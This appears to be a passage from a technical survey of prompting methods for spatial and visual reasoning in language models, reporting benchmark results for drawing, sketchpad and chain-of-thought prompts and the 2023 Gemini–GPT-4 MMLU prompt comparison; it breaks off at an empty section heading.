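Wu and colleagues found that only 26% of GPT-4's final drawings were accurate in map navigation and 24% in tiling. Almost half broke a rule of the task, for example by overlapping two pieces. When the drawing was accurate, GPT-4 answered correctly 65% of the time in navigation and 77% in tiling. If these figures cover all the questions, the overall scores imply that it answered correctly about 52% and 60% of the time when the drawing was inaccurate. Part of that difference may arise because some problems are easier both to draw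 and to answer.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, measured the cost of bad drawings more directly. Each of their 1,000 test problems describes how up to eight objects are arranged and asks about the relation between two of them. The models answered from the description alone, drew a grid before answering, or received a correct grid along with the description:

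| Model | Description only (%) | Draws a grid first (%) | Receives a correct grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

Drawing a grid before answering lowered the scores of all six models tested without extra training, including the four above, while a correct grid raised them. The weak point was the drawing, as GPT-4.1's grids reflected only about half of the relations in the descriptions.

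The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the gains for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues supplied the layout or described it one square at a time, so GPT-4 mostly had to copy and update it. In the later study, a model had to work out a layout that satisfied up to twelve relations at once. A text-grid prompt looks more promising when the problem already contains the grid.

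A model can also record a position without drawing. Wu and colleagues tested navigation around a ring of 12 places, where a model can add the clockwise moves and subtract the anticlockwise ones. Step-by-step reasoning scored 52.5% and the visualisation prompt 49.5%, a difference of six questions. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found that, when prompted to reason, three of four models did substantially better on mazes presented as a list of which squares connect than as a grid of characters.

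Training a model to draw can help even when it later answers without drawing. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to turn descriptions into grids, and its accuracy from the description alone rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. The gain came from this training rather than from a prompt.

### Pictures drawn by code

When GPT-4o reasoned in words about which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching it on the right and going down, it answered "b" instead of "q". Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024), in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, told the model to write Python code that draws the problem and to answer only after considering the picture. Their software ran the code and returned the image to the model.

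This greatly improved GPT-4o's reading of ASCII art. Compared with step-by-step reasoning in text, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 66.0% on digits, from 27.2% to 66.4% on words and from 1.1% to 73.8% on Japanese characters. The results were less even when the model had to follow directions through maps of different shapes:

| Shape of the map | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Whiteboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
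| Circle | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 8 | 61 |
| Triangle | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Square grid | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Square grid turned 45° | 63 | 51 | 52 |

The whiteboard method averaged 52% and step-by-step reasoning 42%. Choosing the best of the three methods for each shape would give 64%. Square grids are easy to express as coordinates, so GPT-4o hardly needed a picture for them, and drawing one lowered its score by 48 points.

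Menon and colleagues also converted the ASCII words directly into images with a fixed procedure. Accuracy was 22.0%, lower than with text alone, so returning a picture is not enough to produce these gains. GPT-4o did better when it chose how to draw each word. But the whiteboard lowered accuracy where the text already showed the answer. On one lettering style, which contains the word itself plus some extra characters, accuracy fell from 100% to 42%.

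Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, let the model repeat the cycle of planning, drawing and looking until it was ready to answer. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the sketchpad:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 37.5 → 45.8 | 62.5 → 66.7 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 32.8 → 96.8 | 25.0 → 66.3 |
| Whether two networks have the same structure | 62.5 → 97.6 | 50.8 → 65.3 |
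| Whether two points in a network are connected | 66.0 → 97.6 | 96.1 → 98.4 |
| Whether a function is convex or concave | 57.0 → 77.3 | 87.2 → 94.9 |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | 80.5 → 71.5 | 84.4 → 94.7 |
| Outcome of a chess game from the final position | 50.4 → 64.2 | 61.1 → 64.6 |

These gains are large, but they come from a prompt and a tool together. The model could run Python, and the library it used to draw networks can also calculate maximum flow, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model gained by looking at its pictures. As a partial test, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's last sketches to a weaker model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B. LLaVA's score rose from 5.8% to 36.7% on chess and from 11.1% to 22.2% on geometry, but only from 7.8% to 10.2% on maximum flow.

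On photographs, the sketchpad also gave the models access to separate vision systems that locate objects, outline them or estimate their distance. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.3% on V\*Bench, which asks about small objects in large images, and from 71.8% to 83.9% at judging which of two points is closer. The second gain is a result of the combined system, because a depth map from another trained system contains information GPT-4o did not extract itself.

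### Training a model to draw

In *multimodal visualization-of-thought*, a model alternates between sentences and pictures of the current state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, used fine-tuning rather than prompting to get this behaviour. They trained Anole-7B, an open-weight model that can produce images, on 5,000 to 7,000 examples of each task. The model saw a small grid world and a list of actions and had to predict where a path through a maze ends, whether someone succeeds in carrying a printer to a table, or whether a walker on a frozen lake falls into a hole.

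| System | Maze (%) | Printer (%) | Frozen lake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anole-7B, trained to answer directly | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Anole-7B, trained to reason in words | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| Anole-7B, trained to reason in words and pictures | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 73.9 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o, shown the trained model's pictures | 85.6 | 64.4 | 80.2 |

Reasoning in words was better on two of the three tasks. It failed on the frozen lake, where 91% of its errors occurred because the model wrote down the wrong coordinates for the holes. Its accuracy fell from 94% on 3×3 lakes to 39% on 6×6 ones, whereas the model trained to draw stayed above 83% at every size. Pictures therefore helped where the scene was hard to describe accurately in words. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) makes a similar point when it criticises an earlier image-generating method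 for being limited to mazes, which models can solve adequately without pictures.

Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the pictures. This kind of model builds an image from tokens, and Li and colleagues added a training penalty for putting probability on image tokens that look very different from the correct one. Without the penalty, the share of correct changes in the maze pictures fell from 93% to 64%, and accuracy on the task fell from 93.0% to 74.7%.

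GPT-4o's scores rose by 12 to 34 points when its input included the trained model's pictures, with no change to GPT-4o itself. But the trained model had learned from the same task, and GPT-4o still did worse than that much smaller model on all three tasks.

### Separating the instruction from the picture

Planning a drawing may help a model by directing its attention, even if nothing is drawn. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *See2Think* with 1,200 problems that a model could not reliably solve from a written description of the image. In one setting, models reasoned in words. In another, they specified drawing actions, such as highlighting an object, cropping or adding a line, but the actions were not carried out. In a third, separate software carried out the actions and returned the new image.

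| Model | Words only (%) | Drawing planned only (%) | Drawing carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 |

Asking for a plan changed the scores by between −2.7 and +1.2 points, and returning the picture changed them by a further −3.4 to +3.0. No model clearly did better with the full method than with words, and GPT-5.5 clearly did worse, particularly on geometry, where its score fell from 81% to 60% with planning and to 46% with pictures. But on questions about the attributes of objects in 3D scenes, its score rose from 59% to 72% with planning alone and to 68% with pictures.

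A model acting as judge gave the requested drawings at least 0.96 out of 1 for relevance on average, but only about 0.6 for how faithfully the software had carried them out. Much of the loss may therefore come from the drawing software. All four models scored lower still when Yan and colleagues returned deliberately misleading pictures, which shows that the models did use what they saw.

Image generators have a similar problem. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had models describe a helpful picture, passed the description to an image generator and gave the resulting image back to the model. Across 13 model-generator pairs on ten tasks, accuracy fell in 106 of 130 cases and by 3.7 points on average. Accuracy still fell with built-in reasoning turned on in the three benchmarks where they tried it.

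The largest losses were on V\*Bench, where accuracy fell by 21 points on average. The sketchpad had added 14 points for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The sketchpad could crop and enlarge the original image, whereas a generator repaints it and may change or drop the small object that the question is about. Yu and colleagues confirmed this on 43 questions where the model had asked for a crop or zoom. The model answered 72% correctly with a real crop and 51% with a generated one.

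Pictures helped consistently on only one task, which asks whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 combinations, by up to 23.8 points. A generated picture can show the imagined scene, which a crop of the original cannot. But the instruction may explain part of the gain. In a controlled run with one combination, adding the picture to the written description raised accuracy by only 1.9 points (95% interval −5.7 to 8.6).

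Giving a model correct pictures helps on problems that call for them. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) presents 546 such problems, on which no leading model of the time scored above 20% from the question alone. Supplying the right intermediate pictures produced an average relative gain of 33.7%, which would raise a score of 15% to about 20%. Like oracle feedback, these pictures give the model information it would not have in ordinary use.

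Models can also do better with a written description of an image than with generated pictures. On 80 questions about simple objects, *Gen-VCoT* (2026) reports 85.0% accuracy from the image alone, 91.2% with an added written list of each object's properties, and 62.5% with generated pictures. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) notes that intermediate images can interfere more with written reasoning as the reasoning continues, and trains models to reason as if they had such images without producing any.

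### Models that already draw

In early 2025, prompting an ordinary model to draw could still raise its score above a reasoning model's. *Visualizing Thought* (2025) had GPT-4o make its own diagrams for planning puzzles. On a hard version of Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, GPT-4o scored 78%, compared with 23.65% for OpenAI's o1-preview. On the standard version, o1-preview scored higher, with 97.8% to GPT-4o's 90.2%.

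Newer models often make a text grid without being told to. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave pictures of mazes to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All of them converted the picture into a grid of text and then traced paths through that grid. Prompting these models to "draw the maze as a grid" would therefore be redundant. It also would not fix their errors in reading the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, described an empty 5×5 maze as 6×6.

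When Yu and colleagues let two sizes of Qwen3-VL choose whether to generate an image, the models did so on only 2% to 12% of questions. Their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of what they scored when reasoning in words. Forcing them to generate an image every time lowered accuracy by up to 12 points on V\*Bench.

A more demanding prompt, combined with tools, still produces large gains. *Vis2State* (2026) requires the model to turn the picture into a precise description of the state that a program can work on, and gives it tools for inspecting the image and running code. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, this raised the accuracy of GLM-5.3-Flash in 33 of 39 categories of visual puzzle, by as much as 59 points, and lowered it in one. Because the prompt and the tools were tested together, the gains can't be credited to the prompt alone. On one set of spatial questions, accuracy stayed at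 29.9% even with both.

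## Four prompting methods on one spatial test: VSI-Bench

Researchers have mostly tested these prompting methods on different tasks, which makes the gains hard to compare. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried step-by-step prompting, voting, a tree prompt and map drawing on one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using one benchmark of questions about indoor videos. The first three methods lowered the model's average score. Drawing a map raised its accuracy, but they tried this on only one task.

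### The benchmark

VSI-Bench (the letters stand for visual-spatial intelligence) has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos filmed in real homes, offices and factories. It covers eight tasks:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many chairs are in the room | Number |
| Absolute distance | How many metres separate the TV and the stove | Number |
| Object size | The longest side of the sofa, in centimetres | Number |
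| Room size | The floor area in square metres | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to the TV | Choice |
| Relative direction | Where the stool is for someone who stands by the stove and faces the TV | Choice |
| Route plan | The missing turns on a route from the bed to the toilet | Choice |
| Appearance order | The order in which four objects first appear | Choice |

Estimates get partial credit. The score is the share of ten limits (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%) that the relative error stays below. If a room measures 50 square metres and the model answers 39, the error is 22%. That is below six of the limits, so the answer scores 60%.

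On a subset of 400 questions, 50 for each task, people averaged 79% and Gemini 48.8%. People scored 94% to 100% on the four multiple-choice tasks and counting, but their scores on sizes and distances were much closer to the models' scores.

### Three prompts that lowered the average

In the plain prompt, Yang and colleagues asked Gemini for only a number or an option letter. For step-by-step prompting, they added "Let's think step by step" and then asked the model to extract its final answer. For voting, they ran that prompt five times and took the most common answer. In the tree prompt, the model wrote three plans, voted for one, wrote three answers based on it and voted again.

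| Method | Tasks tested | Change from the plain prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | All eight | about −4 |
| Vote over five step-by-step answers | All eight | −1.1 |
| Tree prompt | All eight | about −4 |
| Map drawn by the model | Relative distance | +10 |
| Correct map supplied to the model | Relative distance | +20 |

The effects varied by task. Scores for room size and object size fell by 8 to 21 points, while scores for appearance order and absolute distance rose.

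One of Gemini's step-by-step answers suggests why size estimates got worse. To measure a bathroom, it estimated that the room was two toilets wide and three toilets long, put the width of a toilet at 0.4 metres, and calculated an area of about one square metre. Each number in such a calculation is a guess, and the errors compound. If both sides of a room come out 20% too short, the area comes out 36% too small.

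A model that answers directly can instead rely on what rooms and furniture are usually like. Gemini scored 51.5% on object size without seeing the video and about 64% with it. It could therefore get most of its score on that task without measuring anything, and a poor calculation could easily be less accurate than a typical value. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

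Step-by-step prompting did not lower Gemini's accuracy on video questions in general. On 500 questions from VideoMME, a broader video benchmark, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.8%, a net gain of 13 questions that could be due to chance.

### Testing the comparison

Voting seems to help on this test. A single step-by-step answer scored about 4 points below the plain prompt, while a vote over five such answers scored 1.1 points below, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Yang and colleagues did not report a vote over direct answers, which might have beaten the plain prompt.

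Counting votes also works poorly for the half of the tasks that ask for a number, because five estimates of a sofa's length may all differ. The median would make better use of them. The temperature used for the vote is unclear, because the paper's main text gives 1.0 and its appendix gives 0.7.

The tree prompt was a two-stage simplification of tree of thoughts, modelled on Yao and colleagues' writing task. The model had no partial solutions to extend or discard and, unlike in the Game of 24, no quick way to check its choices. The result is therefore evidence about planning and self-selection on these questions, but little evidence about step-by-step search.

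Whether chance could explain the average losses depends on the number of questions. With the full benchmark, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two prompts would be about ±2 points, so chance could explain the 1.1-point loss but would be an unlikely explanation for the 4-point losses. With the 400-question subset, the margin could be as large as ±7 points, and chance could explain all three. Comparing the prompts question by question would narrow both margins. A 21-point fall on one task would be hard to attribute to chance in either case.

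Changes unrelated to reasoning moved the score by similar amounts. On the 400-question subset, showing Gemini the video twice raised its average from 48.8% to 50.9%, and putting the question before the video lowered it to 46.3%.

### Drawing a map first

Psychologists call the layout of a place that a person or animal holds in memory a *cognitive map*. Yang and colleagues asked models to write one down by listing the centre of each relevant object as coordinates on a 10×10 grid, and then to answer the question. They report the accuracy, in percent, on the relative-distance task:

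| Map | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 36 | 40 |
| Drawn by the model | 56 | 42 | 32 |
| Correct map, 10×10 grid | 66 | – | – |
| Correct map, 20×20 grid | 78 | – | – |

All of these scores are even numbers, and the three scores without a map match those models' relative-distance scores on the 400-question subset, so the experiment almost certainly used the 50 relative-distance questions in that subset. If so, Gemini's 10-point gain means it answered 28 questions correctly instead of 23.

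A gain of five questions is too small to establish that the map helped. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +30 points. A paired comparison, which uses only the questions where the two runs differ, is more sensitive. But even if the map corrected five answers and made none wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). If it corrected more than five and made some wrong, the evidence would be weaker. Across all three models, 65 of 150 answers were correct with the map and 61 without it.

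The gain from a correct map is more convincing, especially the rise from 23 to 39 correct answers with the finer grid. But a correct map supplies extra information, as oracle feedback does. The gain shows that Gemini could use a good map and suggests that its own maps were a weak point. Some questions were unanswerable even with the correct map, because it recorded the centres of objects and the questions were about their closest points.

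Gemini's maps were much more accurate over short distances. They got the distance between neighbouring objects right to within one grid square 64% of the time, but never for the objects farthest apart. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model builds separate local pictures of a space rather than a unified one. However, the scoring exaggerates the difference because it allowed the same one-square error at every distance. That error is about 67% of the distance for objects 1.5 squares apart, but only about 11% for objects nine squares apart.

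The experiment does not support the sharp contrast that *Thinking in Space* draws between the failure of reasoning in language and the success of reasoning in pictures. The map was also text, and it was tested on only one of the eight tasks. Even if the 10-point gain is real, using a map for that task alone would raise the benchmark average by only 1.25 points.

### Thirteen more spatial benchmarks

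In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, with seventeen models and thirteen benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about images. VSI-Bench was not among them. The plain prompt described the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant, and the step-by-step prompt added an instruction to write out its thinking before its answer.

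Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of about 3% from step-by-step prompting. These are the average scores of eight models without special training in reasoning:

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Step by step (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5 | 56.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7 | 59.7 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1 | 64.5 | −2.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.8 | 42.2 | −0.6 |
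| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4 | 61.9 | −4.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.3 | 37.2 | −1.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4 | 62.3 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.6 | +0.5 |

Random guessing would score 38.8%, so we can infer little from the small changes for LLaVA-1.6-7B and InternVL3-8B. The other five open-weight models lost 3.2 points on average.

Some of this loss may come from unusable answers. With the step-by-step prompt, InternVL3.5-38B scored 12.7% on MMSI-Bench, which asks about several images at once. Most models tested on the same questions with a blank image scored about 25%. InternVL3.5-38B scored so far below guessing that it probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions. MMSI-Bench and one other benchmark account for more than half of this model's total loss.

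Eight models in the study were made by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images, and seven of them scored below the original model with its plain prompt. Six of the eight did better when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. One of the other two, GThinker, lost 23 points without the reasoning prompt because it often wrote only blank lines.

The loss nearly disappears with OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with the step-by-step prompt and 69.7% without it. GPT-5-nano lost 1.2 points, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gained 0.5 points or less. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the difference between its two scores probably reflects the extra instruction more than the effect of reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models wrote much less. GPT-5-mini's visible reasoning was about 350 characters, compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.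 They suggest that short reasoning leaves less room for invented details, but they did not vary the length to test this.

### The grey-image test

To test whether the models were reasoning from the images, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one. They also added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always the correct answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time with the plain prompt but 43.4% of the time with the step-by-step prompt. The eight models with extra reasoning training chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When one of them, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, it described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave its coordinates, and answered that the cave was below the trees.

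The instructions for OmniSpatial, one of the thirteen benchmarks, tell the model always to pick the most plausible option and never to reply that it lacks information. If those instructions stayed in place, they contradicted the correct answer. But one benchmark in thirteen can change the average by at most 7.7 points, so this conflict cannot explain a 33-point difference.

The test shows that asking a model to reason can make it more likely to describe things that are not there. The test doesn't measure how often this happens with real images, for which "cannot determine" is usually the wrong answer.

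### When the answer follows the sentence

In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) looked for the point where reasoning about a real image goes wrong. The study used short chains of reasoning, up to 512 tokens, and mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether one shape is in front of another.

Zhang first tested whether reasoning lowered accuracy because of its length or because it left the image too far back in the input. When a separate turn of neutral text about the history of paper making replaced the reasoning, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering for all eight models tested. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The harm therefore came from the content of the reasoning.

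The next experiment used 151 photographs with questions about left and right. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer. When seven open-weight models answered directly, mirroring shifted their answers by 69.6 points on average, where 100 would mean that they always followed the image. Zhang then showed each model the mirrored photograph along with its own reasoning about the original, such as a statement that the dog was on the left, but without the conclusion. The shift fell to 3.4 points, which means the picture hardly affected the answers once the models had this written reasoning.

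It is normally sensible for a model to follow its own reasoning, so the harm depends on how often the claims it writes are false. Zhang used drawings of overlapping shapes to examine 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly but wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. This second error happened mostly when the question stated the relation in reverse, for example when the model wrote that F is in front of K and the question asked whether K is behind F.

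This account also implies that step-by-step prompting should raise a model's score when the relation it writes down is more accurate than its direct answer. When answering directly, several models used a shortcut to judge depth: they treated the shape lower in the picture as closer. They relied on this shortcut less when they wrote out their reasoning. On a set of drawings where the shortcut was useless, reasoning raised InternVL3.5-38B's score by 11.6 points but lowered the score of Molmo-7B, which had already read the overlaps well, by 13.1.

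Zhang also reran 600 multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench. Across six open-weight models, step-by-step prompting changed accuracy by −0.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to +1.1. Only Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the six, got clearly worse, falling from 49.3% to 43.7%. So the loss on VSI-Bench does not appear to be general, at least on these questions. But Zhang left out the numerical tasks, which include the size estimates on which Gemini had done worst.

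Newer commercial models showed no clear harm. On a hard set of 576 questions about overlapping shapes, they scored as follows:

| Model | Option letter only (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 |

Only GPT-6 Astra's improvement was statistically significant. These models often reason in hidden text even when the prompt asks for just a letter, so the first column does not show how they score without reasoning.

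When Zhang kept the models' written reasoning the same but swapped the image, Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude answered according to the new image. The other three followed their written reasoning, as the open-weight models had. But Zhang had switched off built-in reasoning for those three during this test, so the settings rather than the models may explain the difference.

### Where longer reasoning helps

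Reasoning seems to help more on spatial tasks that require remembering or combining information than on tasks that mainly require looking. In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,680 questions about videos, showing them only the footage before each question. Versions of models with reasoning scored 3.9 points higher on average than versions without it on questions about things no longer in view, such as where an object had been or whether the camera had visited a place before. On questions about the current view, they scored 1.0 point lower. In 60% to 80% of the wrong answers that Li and colleagues examined, the reasoning relied on spatial claims with no basis in the video.

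The gains can be much larger on puzzles. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) used puzzles in which a model must find a path that satisfies several rules. Qwen3-14B solved 12.6% of them with its reasoning mode on and 1.2% with it off. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 5.2% with it on and 1.4% with it off. An evaluator who tested only direct answers would have concluded that neither model could do these puzzles.

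*Thinking in Structures* (2026) reports smaller and more uneven benefits from reasoning on questions about physical structures. Gemini 3 Pro did better with a high reasoning setting than with a low one on most kinds of question, but worse on volume and on questions that combined several views. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B did better than the ordinary version overall, but worse on area. The two Qwen versions were trained differently, so only the Gemini comparison holds the model fixed.

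*VIEW2SPACE* (2026) also found that models had trouble combining views. Requiring models to reason lowered the accuracy of some. Their reasoning was often long and repetitive, made little use of the different views, and sometimes ended without a decision.

An ambiguous question can have the same effect. *When More Is Less* (2026) describes a picture in which a teddy bear is to the right of a cat from the camera's viewpoint but to the left from the cat's own. A model that reasoned step by step picked one viewpoint, inferred that the bear could not be on the left, and got the question wrong. Step-by-step reasoning led to the right answer when the starting facts were clear, as with a cat standing on an umbrella.

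Training can make the written claims more reliable. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% on VSI-Bench for a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on spatial reasoning examples and 3D scene reconstruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45% on the full benchmark in 2024. The gain comes from the whole training method, so it does not show how much a reasoning prompt alone would add, but it does show that a model can reason in writing and still score high on this test.

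### Step-by-step prompting as a default

An evaluator who uses one prompt for every benchmark will understate some models, and the results of Kancheti and colleagues make it possible to estimate by how much. The last column below takes the better of the two prompts on each of the thirteen benchmarks and averages the scores:

| Model | Step by step throughout (%) | Plain prompt throughout (%) | Better prompt for each benchmark (%) |
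|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.5 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.9 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 65.1 | 66.4 |

Using a step-by-step prompt by default would leave a gap of about 3 to 5 points for the three open-weight models, while a plain prompt would leave almost none. For GPT-4o, the gap would be 1.4 points with the plain prompt and 0.9 with the step-by-step prompt. The last column is slightly too high because the same questions are used to choose the prompt and to score it.

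Zero-shot chain-of-thought is therefore a poor choice as the only prompting method for testing older open-weight models on questions about what an image shows. With the newest commercial models, the choice between zero-shot chain-of-thought and direct answers matters much less, though the amount of built-in reasoning may still matter. Direct answers are not a safer default for every task, since Qwen3-14B solved ten times as many path puzzles with reasoning as without it.

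Testing both prompts on a small set of separate questions for each task would show which one to use for that task. On VSI-Bench, the choice could be to ask directly for the size of a sofa but let the model reason about the order in which objects appeared.

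## Different prompts for different models: the 2023 MMLU comparison of Gemini and GPT-4

The best prompt can differ between models as well as between tasks, which makes it hard to say which of two models is better. In December 2023, Google introduced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The exam's creators put human experts at 89.8%. *Gemini* (2023) called the model the first to pass that mark and gave the previous record as 86.4%, set by GPT-4. But the two scores came from different prompting methods, and GPT-4 was ahead when both models got five worked examples and answered once.

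### How Google reached 90%

GPT-4's 86.4% was OpenAI's own published figure for a five-example prompt, with which Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. For the 90.04%, Google used a new method called *uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought*, which switches between a vote and a direct answer:

1. Sample 32 chains of reasoning and count their final answers.
2. If the most common answer has a large enough share of the votes, return it.
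3. Otherwise, ignore the reasoning and return the model's greedy answer without any chain of thought.

Suppose the threshold is 60% (an invented figure). If 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in B, the method returns B. If only 14 (44%) do, it returns the direct answer. The idea is that reasoning may do more harm than good when the chains disagree this much. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions rather than its test questions.

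Google also ran this method on GPT-4:

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Vote or greedy answer, depending on the threshold | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini by 2.7 |

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance could explain the 0.2-point difference but not the others. Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 only with the method Google had devised.

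The threshold added 5 points to Gemini Ultra's voted score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. The method always returns either the vote or the greedy answer, so Gemini Ultra's greedy answer must have been right and its vote wrong on at least 5% of the questions. By the same argument, the vote must have corrected a wrong greedy answer on at least 6%. Reasoning therefore corrected many of Gemini Ultra's answers and made many others wrong, and the level of agreement among the chains was a good indicator of which had happened. With GPT-4, either reasoning made few right answers wrong or the level of agreement did not show which ones.

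The report also used different methods for the two models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Google reported a lead of more than 5 points over GPT-4V, comparing a vote over 32 Gemini answers to each question (62.4%) with a single GPT-4V answer (56.8%). With single answers from both, Gemini's lead was 2.6 points. Google did label the method beside each score.

### Microsoft's reply

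Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, already had an elaborate method for GPT-4. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, had introduced *Medprompt* a month earlier and tested it on MedQA, 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It raised GPT-4's score from 81.4% with five fixed examples to 90.2%. They added its components one at a time:

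| Component | How it works | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | A program finds the five training questions most similar to the test question and puts them in the prompt | 2.2 |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4 | Each example includes a chain of thought that GPT-4 wrote and that led to the right answer | 3.4 |
| Vote with shuffled options | GPT-4 answers five times with the options in a different order, and the most common answer wins | 2.2 |

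These gains add up to 7.8 points, one point less than the full difference. Nori and colleagues warn that the figures are approximate, because the components interact and testing them in a different order would have given different results. Shuffling the options counteracts a model's tendency to favour certain positions, such as the first option, and makes the chains more varied. The method needs training questions with known answers, so part of the gain may come from extra information.

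GPT-4 scored higher when it had written the reasoning in the prompt's examples itself. With five fixed examples and no vote, it scored 86.9% with its own reasoning and 83.8% with reasoning that experts had written for Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned on medical questions. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and more detailed, which may explain the difference. It may also have suited GPT-4 better than reasoning written for another model.

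*Steering at the Frontier*, a Microsoft blog post of 12 December 2023, applied Medprompt to all of MMLU. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. An extended version, *Medprompt+*, reached 90.10% by also using simpler prompts and combining the answers according to GPT-4's confidence in them. This put GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra by 0.06 points, or about eight questions, which is far too small a difference to be meaningful. Most customers could not have reproduced the score at the time, because OpenAI did not yet give the public access to the probabilities Microsoft used to calculate confidence.

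Using only simple prompts, Microsoft also reported much higher GPT-4 scores on other benchmarks than those in Google's table. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 68.4% without examples, compared with 52.9% in Google's test with four examples. On HumanEval, it scored 87.8%, compared with the 67.0% that Google had taken from OpenAI. Prompts may not explain all of these differences, or all of GPT-4's gain on MMLU, because Microsoft used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at least for MMLU, and OpenAI's published scores were for an earlier version.

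Both companies used a method that suited the model they were promoting. Google ran its method on both models, but Microsoft compared its new GPT-4 scores with the Gemini scores Google had published, so we don't know how Gemini Ultra would have done with Medprompt+. The results show only that GPT-4 did better when the models were given five examples and answered once, and that the two were level when each used the best method reported for it, with about thirty calls per question.

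### Medprompt and a reasoning model

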